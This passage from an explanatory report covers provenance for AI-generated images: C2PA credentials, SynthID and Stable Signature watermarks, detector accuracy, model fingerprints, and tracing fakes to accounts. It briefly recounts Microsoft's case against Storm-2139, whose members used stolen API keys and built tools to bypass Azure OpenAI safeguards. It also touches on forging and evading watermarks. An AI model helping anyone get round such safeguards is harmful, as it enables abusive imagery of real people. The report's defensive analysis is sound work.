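Both methods record provenance, meaning a file's origin and later changes. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) distinguish recording provenance from recognising AI images. Software that guesses from visual traces whether a picture is synthetic usually can't tell which tool made it, but a mark can identify the tool if the tool added one and the mark survived.

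### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for Content Credentials. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. If someone asked an image tool that follows the standard to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph, the tool would create the record roughly as follows.

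1. The tool writes statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. One of them must list actions such as "created" or "edited", and a field can show that an AI system performed them. The tool can also list the original photograph as an "ingredient" of the new one.
2. The tool calculates a hash of the edited picture. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function derives from the file's data, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different string. The tool adds the hash to the record, which ties the record to this exact file.
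3. The tool gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
4. The tool can send a hash to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed statement of the time. This lets people check the record even after the signer's certificate has expired.
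5. The tool puts the finished record in the file.

Software that checks the file recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The two will differ if someone has since changed the picture, and the signature will no longer be valid if someone has changed the record.

A signature alone doesn't show who signed, because anyone can create a pair of keys. The signer therefore needs a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the identity of the key's owner. Websites use the same kind of certificate for secure connections. C2PA (2025) describes a public list of the authorities it accepts and a programme in which companies show that their products meet its security requirements.

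Software documentation on docs.rs distinguishes a "valid" record, which is intact, from a "trusted" one, whose certificate also traces to an authority on the list. A fraudster could make a valid record with a certificate they made themselves, but checking software should not report it as trusted.

Two checking tools may still disagree about a record because C2PA is moving from an interim trust list to a permanent one. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, but its own Verify website has continued to use it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

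### What a valid record proves

A valid and trusted record shows that a particular company's software or device signed certain statements about a file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, or that the picture gives a fair impression of what happened. C2PA says so in its guide to the standard.

The record also doesn't have to name a person. The core standard covers the file's history, and optional extensions cover people's identities. For example, a credential from ChatGPT can show that OpenAI's service produced a picture without showing which customer asked for it.

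The history can have gaps. If someone crops a signed photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. If they then open the cropped version in one that does, that program can sign a new record. Under C2PA, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the record may not list it.

Viewers also have to trust the editing tool's check of the ingredients. The tool checks the original holiday photograph when somebody adds it, and stores the result. The edited version doesn't usually contain the original's data, so viewers cannot recalculate the original's hash themselves.

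A picture without a record of its origin may be genuine or fake. Most image tools and cameras have never added such a record, and files can easily lose one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes of this loss. A screenshot is a new file that contains the visible picture but not the record.

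C2PA's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the record online, where software can find it by using the picture's fingerprint (a set of numbers that describes its content) or an invisible watermark in the picture.

### How an invisible watermark works

SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, uses two neural networks for images. An encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a detector scores how strongly any picture shows the encoder's pattern of changes.

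Developers train the two networks together. The training program gives the detector marked and unmarked pictures, many of them cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, and adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes. The encoder has to work within a limit:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked version, d measures how different they look, and ε is the largest difference the developers allow. A higher ε makes the mark easier to detect after the picture is damaged, but also easier to see. The encoder can also hide a message, such as a code for the company or model that made the picture. The longer the message, the harder it is to keep the mark both invisible and durable.

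Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on people to judge whether the mark was visible, because automatic measures missed obvious flaws. During development, team members looked at an original picture beside its marked copy and tried to pick out the marked one. The team wanted their success rate to be within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Pictures with large flat areas, such as simple logos, are especially hard to mark invisibly, so a company may leave some of them unmarked.

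For their published tests, the researchers used SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common alterations, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set the detector's threshold so that about 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be mistaken for marked ones.

| Alterations at their strongest setting | Marks found, SynthID-O | Marks found, best rival |
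|---|---|---|
| All 30 alterations | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several alterations combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are impressive for everyday alterations, but Google tested its own product, and the table doesn't measure how well the mark resists skilled attempts to remove it. An error rate of 0.1% is also too high for some purposes, because a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs at that threshold would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

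To choose a threshold, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing a picture's score with the scores of many pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of unmarked pictures in the comparison. If n is 9,999 and four of them score at least as high as the new picture, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. Software with a limit of 0.1% would report a watermark. A similar comparison with marked pictures can identify unclear cases, for which the software gives no answer. The method does not depend on how the scores are distributed, but it works well only if the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload.

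### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

SynthID marks a picture after an image model has finished it. Google can therefore use one encoder for all its models, including future ones, and a detector works regardless of which model made the picture. The developers can also measure the mark's effect on quality more easily, because they can compare each picture with and without it. However, this method slightly reduces quality and requires some extra computing.

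A mark that software adds after an image is generated works well for a hosted service, where the company controls every step. It offers little protection when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they can skip that step. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem by building the mark into the image model.

Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of a picture, and a final network expands the result into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues retrained only that final network, so that every picture it produced contained a chosen code of 48 bits (zeros and ones). The retraining took about a minute on one graphics chip and used fewer than 500 images. Because the network adds the code as it produces the picture, users have no separate marking step to skip. Someone who has the model's parameters can still change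 them, so a built-in mark is more useful against casual users than against determined ones.

The researchers detected 99% of unaltered pictures from the model and 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original size. Their threshold would falsely flag one in a billion unmarked pictures. They calculated that rate because measuring it directly would have taken billions of pictures.

A built-in mark is tied to one model, so a company with several models, each updated every few months, might need to run many detectors on every picture or train a single detector that recognises all the marks. Some built-in methods also reduce the variety of pictures a model produces, which is hard to notice in testing.

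### Matching a hidden code

To test for a 48-bit code, the detector reads 48 bits from a picture and counts how many match the code. Compression or cropping can flip some of the bits, so requiring all 48 to match would miss many marked pictures. Fernandez and colleagues treated a picture as marked if at least 41 bits matched.

An unmarked picture contains no code, but the detector still reads 48 bits from it. If each bit is equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of the others, about 24 will match by chance. The probability of at least 41 matches is

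P(M ≥ 41) = [C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000031

M is the number of matches, and C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 of the 48 bits match. Of the about 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, about 88 million match the code in at least 41 places. An unmarked picture therefore has about a 3.1 in 10 million chance of passing.

That is a very low error rate for the question of whether a company's model made a picture. It is much too high for finding out which customer made it. Suppose the company gives each of a million accounts its own random code and compares an unmarked picture with all of them. The chance of at least one match is

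1 − (1 − 0.00000031)¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 27%

More than a quarter of unmarked pictures would be wrongly traced to at least one customer. To reduce these errors, the company can require more matches, use longer codes, or do both.

| Code length | Matches required | Wrong bits allowed | Chance of matching one code | Chance of matching any of a million codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 41 | 7 | 3.1 in 10 million | 27% |
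| 48 bits | 44 | 4 | 7.6 in 10 billion | 0.08% |
| 48 bits | 47 | 1 | 1.7 in 10 trillion | 1.7 in 10 million |
| 136 bits | 116 | 20 | 6 in a quintillion | 6 in a trillion |

With a 48-bit code, a company that wants fewer than one false match in a million pictures can allow only one wrong bit, so a little damage would hide the customer's identity. With a 136-bit code, the length of the message in SynthID-O, the company could allow 20 wrong bits and false matches would still be extremely unlikely.

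Fernandez and colleagues measured how damage to a picture affects identification of the user. With 100,000 possible users, they named the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures but only 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They never named the wrong user. Someone who posts several pictures is easier to identify, since a single undamaged code may be enough.

The calculations in the table depend on the bits behaving like independent coin flips, which bits from real detectors often don't. Fernandez and colleagues found that their detector's raw output on ordinary pictures favoured particular values and that the bits were correlated, so they corrected this before running the test. Gowal and colleagues also warn against assuming independent coin flips, which is why they compare scores with those of real pictures. Without such precautions, false matches could be far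 more common than calculated.

### Who marks images now

OpenAI has added Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that it was also adding SynthID, a watermark, to images made through ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It opened a public website that checks pictures for both marks, and extended the site to audio in July. The two complement each other because a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while a credential can hold more detail.

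Google had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a detector website for the general public. By then, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). These totals include items that may have since lost their marks.

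The website recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has a separate detector for its products. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several websites. Even if none of the websites finds a mark, the picture could come from a tool they don't cover.

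Google's site returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google warns of rare false alarms and advises people to collect other evidence before making a decision. The site limits daily use and forbids automated bulk checks, so a journalist can check a suspicious photograph but a researcher can't scan a million posts. The limits probably help protect the watermark, since people who can query a detector freely can learn more about how to fool it.

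In August 2026, Google decided to let users remove the visible marks from its AI images but kept the invisible ones (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Without a visible mark to inform everyone who sees the picture, the invisible one helps only if somebody becomes suspicious and checks for it, or if a platform checks for them.

Google's products handle more than a million such checks a day, while OpenAI's tools alone produce roughly 570 million images a day, so people probably check only a small share of the images they see. Most of the images OpenAI's tools produce never need checking.

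### Lost, damaged and forged marks

A watermark is harder to lose than a credential, but heavy editing or compression can damage it. Results for one watermark don't apply to another. SynthID-O did very well on cropped and rotated images in Google's tests, but Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union service for journalists, reports that Meta called its detector a preview and said heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

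A picture that ChatGPT made before May 2026 would not have the SynthID watermark, so a detector could find nothing even though nobody had tampered with the picture.

Someone might also exploit the liar's dividend directly by forging a watermark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as AI-made. To make forgery harder, Gowal and colleagues train the encoder to produce a different pattern for each picture, so that copying a pattern to another picture is less likely to work. They also suggest storing fingerprints of generated images. A company could then require a suspicious picture to match a stored fingerprint as well as contain the right code. Storing fingerprints costs money, though, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

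Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That is probably enough to stop many people who act on impulse, but it may do little against a state campaign or a well-paid fraudster.

Tools that don't mark their images are a larger gap, because people need no skill to avoid marks when using them. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can choose one that doesn't add a watermark.

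Marks are probably more common on harmless pictures than on harmful ones, because someone planning a fraud has a reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its images. Most people making a birthday card have no reason to avoid ChatGPT or Gemini. But many people who make harmful images are careless and can still be caught through the marks.

Fake photographs of Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread on Threads, X and Instagram in late 2026. One popular forensic detector, which looks for visual traces instead of a deliberate mark, rated them "93% real", and another also rated them as real. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's SynthID site found a watermark from OpenAI's tools in both a blurry version and a sharper one. Novak also relied on the lack of any reliable report that the scene had happened, because a watermark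 doesn't show how much of a picture is fake.

### What platforms do with the marks

Few people will visit a detector website before sharing a picture, so much depends on whether social networks read and display the marks. The evidence from Instagram is discouraging. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users' complaints that the "AI Content" label appeared on photographs after minor edits, such as removing the background in the design program Canva. AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. The site suggests that Instagram may be reacting to metadata or traces of processing instead of recognising AI images.

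These complaints don't measure how often Instagram gets a label wrong, since users rarely report correct labels. A proper audit would involve uploading many pictures of known origin, half of them marked, and recording separately whether the mark is still in the file after the upload and whether the platform shows a label. A platform may preserve a credential without displaying it. It may also read the credential during upload, add a label, and then discard it, so the next person to download the picture has no credential to check.

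In December 2026, Meta said it would restrict recommendations of realistic AI images, videos and audio on Instagram and Facebook if the people posting them had not disclosed the use of AI. Creators can appeal if Meta misidentifies their work (Puri, 2026, *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). A month earlier, X had begun testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

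Meta's rule should matter most to engagement farmers, who need recommendations to reach people who don't follow them. It doesn't affect sexual images that students send one another in private messages. It also applies only to pictures that Meta recognises as AI-made, so people who use unmarked tools may gain an advantage unless Meta's other detection methods work well.

### Ro Khanna's family photograph

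Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photo of himself and his father watching the Ohio State-Michigan football game. Viewers noticed garbled lettering and distorted family pictures in the background, according to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026). X users added a note under the post: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool."

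Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur one of the family pictures for privacy, and that he and his father had watched most of the game together. Marsden reported this explanation in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, and Novak found that it failed to convince many people.

Both the detector's result and Khanna's explanation can be correct. When someone asks an image tool for a small change, the tool often redraws the whole picture, and the company's software watermarks the new version. The watermark is the same whether the user blurred one face or invented the entire scene. Redrawing the whole picture could also explain why lettering elsewhere came out garbled.

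The wording of the results makes it easier to mistake an edited image for a wholly artificial one. Google's detector reports that a file "was made or edited" with its AI. OpenAI tells users of its own site that a positive result means its tools generated the image, but cautions on the same page that the result doesn't confirm whether the image is accurate or unedited. Someone who reads only OpenAI's first statement could reasonably conclude that the whole scene was artificial.

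A Content Credential could have been more informative, by listing an edit and identifying an earlier photograph as the source. But it would not have shown that the earlier photograph was genuine unless a camera or another trusted source had signed that photograph too. The unedited original would be better evidence, but publishing it would reveal the relatives Khanna wanted to protect.

The watermark therefore neither proves nor contradicts Khanna's account. The same confusion could harm someone with more at stake. If a witness uses an AI tool to blur a bystander's face in a photograph of a crime, the watermark gives the accused an easy excuse to call the whole photograph fake.

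### Photographs signed by the camera

A camera can sign genuine photographs when it takes them, as an alternative to marking artificial ones. The camera holds a private key, calculates the photograph's hash, and signs a record of when and how it took the picture. A news photographer's editing software and the newspaper's publishing system can then add each of their changes to the record.

Leica, Sony, Canon and Nikon have offered cameras that can mark photographs with their origin, according to imgkey, a website that tracks adoption. Phones matter more because people take most photographs with them. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs without a separate app, and the company planned to bring the feature to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's products would begin to show whether content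 came from "AI or a camera" (The National, 2026).

A camera's signature helps an honest photographer prove where a picture came from, and it works without the cooperation of people who make fakes. A fraudster with an open-weight model can avoid a watermark but can't easily produce a trusted signature from a Leica.

The signature shows that a particular device captured the picture, but not that the scene was genuine. A camera will sign a photograph of actors in borrowed uniforms, or of another picture. The signature's reliability also depends on the device's security. Nikon suspended signing on one of its cameras in 2025 after a flaw was discovered, according to imgkey, and C2PA marked the affected certificates as untrusted on its trust list. Software that checks signatures needs an up-to-date copy of the list to recognize such changes.

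A missing camera signature is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more genuine photographs are signed. Suppose an election produces 1,000 genuine photographs and 100 fakes, and none of the fakes has a trusted camera signature. If cameras sign 1% of the genuine photographs, 990 genuine photographs and 100 fakes are unsigned, so about 9.2% of unsigned pictures are fake, compared with 9.1% of all pictures. If cameras sign 90% of the genuine photographs, only 100 genuine photographs are unsigned, so half of the unsigned pictures are fake.

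Widespread signing would therefore make a missing signature more suspicious, which could be unfair to people with older phones or good reasons to remove a record. C2PA says it does not want to create two classes of media and advises against judging a file solely by whether it has a credential. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that a missing record can lower trust anyway. It also warns that people may lose control over personal information. A photographer documenting police violence might want to prove that the pictures came from a camera without revealing when and where they were taken.

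## How investigators trace a fake to its maker

Attribution means establishing which tool, account, person or sponsor is behind a piece of media. It can involve five questions, and a different party usually holds the evidence for each.

| Question | Main evidence | Where the chain often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the picture synthetic? | The original photograph, a watermark, a forensic detector | No original turns up and the tool left no mark |
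| Which model made it? | A watermark or a model's fingerprint | The model is new or modified |
| Which account requested it? | The tool company's logs | The model ran on a private computer |
| Who used the account? | Payment and connection records, devices, witnesses | Somebody stole, bought or shared the account |
| For whom did that person act? | Payments, internal documents, patterns across many accounts | Only the operator and the sponsor know of the arrangement |

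Investigators don't always need all five answers. When a student shows classmates a sexual image, witnesses can often name the maker without knowing anything about the model. In a fraud, police can trace the payments instead of the picture. All five answers matter most when an anonymous account posts a fake and no money changes hands.

### Is the picture synthetic?

The best proof that somebody altered a photograph is usually the original, which also shows what changed. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that somebody submitted to show that a fire hazard outside a shop was gone. The original shows two parked vehicles that are missing from the submitted version.

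Often no original turns up, and a fully generated picture never had one. If the file has no watermark or Content Credential either, people may try a forensic detector, which is software that estimates from traces in a file whether it is synthetic. Developers train such software on large collections of real and synthetic pictures. Many detectors use an existing vision model to turn a picture x into a list of numbers, e(x), and combine those numbers into a score:

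s(x) = w · e(x) + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The detector flags a picture if its score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

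A detector relies on whatever separated real from synthetic pictures in its training data. That may be a trace that only certain generators leave, or something irrelevant, such as the level of file compression. The detector can therefore do very well on pictures similar to its training data and fail on pictures from a social network.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated in 2024. The 1,975 images and 45 hours of video came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, and from posts that X users had flagged. Seven people labelled the material, mainly by tracing it to its source, and left out items they could not classify. Three open-source image detectors had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on the data their developers had used, but 0.52 to 0.56 on the new images.

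The best commercial products classified 82% of the images and 78% of the videos correctly. The best image product rarely flagged a real picture but missed 29% of the fakes. People mostly submitted media they could not judge themselves, so this was probably a harder test than a random sample of posts.

Better training can close much of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% with one of the same open-source designs by choosing better training settings. The commercial advantage may therefore come more from training than from any secret technique.

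Training also has to continue as new generators appear. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a detector from their company, BitMind. The company runs a competition in which some participants make new fakes and others try to detect them. On images from generators that an early version had not seen, later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902. BitMind tested its own product, but it also reported that, with a threshold that flagged only 1% of real videos, the detector caught just 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

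In a more recent test, from October 2026, Yu and colleagues used news stories and fact-checks to find 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tried 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models prompted to classify the images. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

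The ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs.

General-purpose models can use knowledge about the world as well as traces in the pixels to detect fakes. One of them, Kimi K3, classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. This works best for famous places and well-reported events, because a model has no comparable knowledge about somebody's kitchen.

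Local edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 edited images, and for 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. None of the 24 detectors correctly told the two shop photographs apart. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that people struggle with edits that leave most of a photograph unchanged.

Companies can claim much higher accuracy for their detection tools than independent tests find. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial tools for detecting fake images on 232 political images from social media. Several companies claimed more than 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the nine tools scored below 65%, and the best scored 93.5%. About 86% of the images were fake, so only four of the tools did better than a program that labeled every image fake. None of the three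 video tools did better than labeling every video fake.

Detectors also performed poorly in newer video tests. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) compared real political footage with 10,800 clips of invented politicians generated by eight open-weight models. Published detectors had an AUC between 0.448 and 0.781, where 0.5 is chance. At thresholds set to flag 5% of real videos in the training data, the detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips. *DF26* (2026), a test with generated videos of people speaking in public, also found that several leading detectors performed close to chance.

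### What a detector's verdict is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags, if fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of images are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real images. Of 10,000 images, 100 are fake and 9,900 are real. The detector flags 95 fakes and 495 real images, so only 95 of the 590 flagged images, or 16%, are fake. In general,

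share of flagged images that are fake = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all images that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real images it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to this example and to two results from Yu and colleagues.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Flagged images that are fake, if 1% of all images are | The same, if 50% of all images are |
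|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 28% | 97% |
| Average of ten conventional detectors | 28% | 12% | 2% | 70% |

Gemini misses far more fakes than the imaginary detector, but its flags are more reliable because it raises fewer false alarms. The 1% column roughly fits a platform that scans every upload, while the 50% column may better fit a fact-checker who looks only at pictures that readers already doubt. The same software can therefore be useful in a newsroom but unfair as an automatic filter.

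Livernoche and colleagues tested the detector in the Canadian election study on posts from the same platforms and found that it correctly classified 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fakes. It flagged 5.86% of the election images. If its accuracy was the same on those images, about 6.6% of them were fake, and about 13% of the flagged images were real. The very low false-alarm rate makes the detector good enough to estimate how common fakes are, but too many of its flags would be wrong to justify accusing individual posters.

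A detector's verdict of "real" can be very weak evidence. Two popular detectors labeled the fake golf-course photographs of Donald Trump, which supposedly showed him kissing his assistant Natalie Harp, as real. If those detectors performed like the average conventional detector in Yu and colleagues' test, someone who had thought the photographs were equally likely to be real or fake should lower the chance of a fake only from 50% to 45%. According to Novak, ZeroGPT, one of the two detectors, is among the top Google results for people who want to check a picture, and people often cite such tools to argue that a fake is real.

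Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Yu and colleagues found that many detectors miss the same pictures, so a second "real" result may only repeat the first detector's mistake.

### Which model made it?

A watermark that survived editing in Adobe Photoshop showed that the Trump photographs were made with OpenAI's tools. A comparison with real photographs of Harp showed that the woman in them was somebody else. Neither finding identified the maker. Millions of people can use those tools, and Novak could not tell which of the circulating versions came first, so even the earliest known post may not lead to the maker.

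Many pictures carry no watermark, but their fine texture may still contain a fingerprint, a set of slight regularities that a model's design and training leave in everything it makes. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when Marra and colleagues showed that each generative adversarial network leaves a distinct fingerprint. Nobody adds the fingerprint deliberately, so investigators can look for it without the cooperation of the company that made the model.

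Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, built software that looks for fingerprints in small squares of a picture, each 64 pixels wide. For every square pᵢ, a neural network gives each candidate model k a score fₖ(pᵢ). The software then combines the squares:

total score for model k = Σ wᵢ fₖ(pᵢ)

The weights wᵢ prevent double-counting of pixels where squares overlap. The software names the generator with the highest total. It was right for 98.9% of pictures from 25 known generators that had all received the same descriptions, and for 95% of pictures in a less controlled collection with 27 generators.

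Livne and colleagues also tested whether the software was using fine texture. When they removed the finest detail from the pictures, accuracy fell sharply. When they added the fine detail of one model's output to real photographs, the software increasingly attributed those photographs to that model. The result supports their explanation, but it also means a match is not conclusive, because a picture can carry the texture of a model that did not make it. They did not test the software against people who deliberately try to fool it.

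The more common problem is that the model isn't on the software's list. Software with a closed list of 25 models must choose one of them, even for a picture from a 26th model or a real photograph. If 30% of the pictures in an investigation come from unlisted models, the software can correctly identify the source of at most 70%, however accurate it was in laboratory tests. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) points out that most methods can identify only generators included in their training data, while developers keep releasing new ones.

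Software can instead label an image "unknown" when no candidate generator is a clear match. Livne and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from 17 generators and added pictures from ten others. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on a combined measure of how well it identified known models and rejected unknown ones. It did worst with modified versions of known models, which it attributed with high confidence to a related model.

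This is a serious weakness for tracing hobbyists, who often use modified models. Most of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted are adapters for existing models. Investigators can add a model to the list if they have labelled examples of its output. With ten examples per model, Livne and colleagues' software correctly sorted 72% of pictures from nine additional generators. But investigators have no such examples for an adapter that someone trains at home and never shares.

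Modified and related models also make it harder to interpret results such as the 99% rating for Flux that SightEngine gave several of Operation Overload's pictures. In Livne and colleagues' analysis, most models in the Flux family had similar fingerprints, including HiDream, which reuses one of Flux's components. A high score for Flux may therefore be better evidence that a picture came from the Flux family than that it came from a particular model.

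Even correctly identifying the tool that made a picture may not help investigators much. They can ask the company behind a hosted tool for records, but if the picture came from an open-weight model, anybody who downloaded that model could have made it.

### Which account requested it?

A hosted service may have a record of the request that produced a fake. A typical log can link an account to a time, an internet address and a prompt, and sometimes to the image itself. Companies differ in what they keep and for how long, and a deleted log usually cannot be recovered.

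Finding the entry for a particular image can be difficult even in a complete log. OpenAI's tools make about 4 billion images a week, or roughly 400,000 a minute, so knowing the exact minute an image was made would still leave hundreds of thousands of candidates. The company therefore needs a stored copy or fingerprint of the image, a distinctive instruction to search for, or a hidden code that identifies the account.

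Payment records can connect an account to a name, because a subscription usually requires a card and billing address. Free accounts may have only an email address. If somebody used an app built on another company's model, the two companies may each hold only some of the records.

Outsiders generally have to go through the courts to get this information. Police can ask for a warrant or an order. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a company disclose what it knows about the account. This often takes two steps, because the tool company may have only an internet address, and the internet provider then has to identify the subscriber who was using it. The provider may have deleted its records by then, or the trail may lead to a country that won't cooperate.

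A company can also use its own records to pursue a user. In July 2026, xAI sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children he had generated with Grok (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Because xAI owns the model and runs the service, it is unusually well placed to link images to an account. Such suits may deter people who have given a company their name, but they come after the images exist. A company whose safeguards have failed also has its own reasons to emphasise the user's responsibility.

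None of these records exist when somebody runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that open video models can run on a single consumer graphics card. In these cases, investigators must start from the account that posted the fake, or from a witness, a payment or a threat. A site that hosts adapters may have download records, but a popular adapter can have hundreds of users, and a download doesn't show what a person did with it.

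Once police have a suspect, the suspect's computer may provide better evidence than a company could. It can contain the model, the victim's source photographs, rejected attempts and the finished picture. Some programs also save the prompt and settings inside each image file. These traces can confirm a suspicion, but they rarely help police find a suspect.

### Who used the account?

An account holder is not necessarily the person who typed the request. Families share computers, colleagues share passwords, and thieves use other people's logins.

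In its case against a group it calls Storm-2139, Microsoft says members used customers' stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, to reach its Azure OpenAI service. They built tools to bypass the service's safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual pictures of celebrities. An investigator who traced an image only as far as the account would have blamed a customer whose key had been stolen.

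Microsoft sued unnamed defendants in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Members then speculated in their chat channels about who had been exposed, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, the company named four people it accused of developing the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also located two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

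The case is encouraging because Microsoft traced stolen keys to named people. But this took a large company with its own investigators, a court order and some careless defendants. A teenager targeted by a classmate with a free nudify app has no investigators or court order, though the classmate may also be careless. Microsoft also still had to prove its accusations in court, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce in Iran.

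People can also buy accounts made by someone else. Graphika's *PuppetMaster* examines a seller, mostly using the name Salva Store, that created fake Facebook accounts later used by the Chinese operation Spamouflage. Graphika has high confidence that the seller is in Bangladesh. An investigator who looked only at where the accounts came from could therefore conclude that the operation was run from Bangladesh, or that the seller was a propagandist.

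### The privacy of people who have done no harm

The records that identify a fraudster can also identify a satirist who makes a realistic clip of a president, or a dissident who illustrates an article with an image tool. These people may have good reasons to hide from a government, an employer or an angry crowd. The more reliably a company can connect each picture to a customer, the more useful its records are to anyone who wants to silence that customer.

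American courts have developed tests for deciding when a plaintiff may unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 case about anonymous messages, a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the speakers, specify the statements at issue and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Under such a test, a politician cannot unmask a critic merely by filing a lawsuit.

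The test seems to suit deepfakes fairly well. A woman who finds a sexual image of herself that she never agreed to can use the image itself to show the harm, and the maker has little legitimate interest in anonymity. An official who objects to an obviously absurd picture has a much weaker case. Realistic, unlabelled political fakes are harder to judge, because the maker's followers may recognise a joke that strangers take for news.

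A court can't protect a satirist in a country where mocking the leader is a crime, so the satirist's best protection may be for the company to have no record to hand over. But deleting logs quickly hurts victims, who may discover an image months after somebody made it. A sensible compromise would be to store identifying records for a limited time, keep specific ones longer when somebody reports harm, and release them only if an independent judge orders it. This would still fail some satirists and some victims.

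### For whom did that person act?

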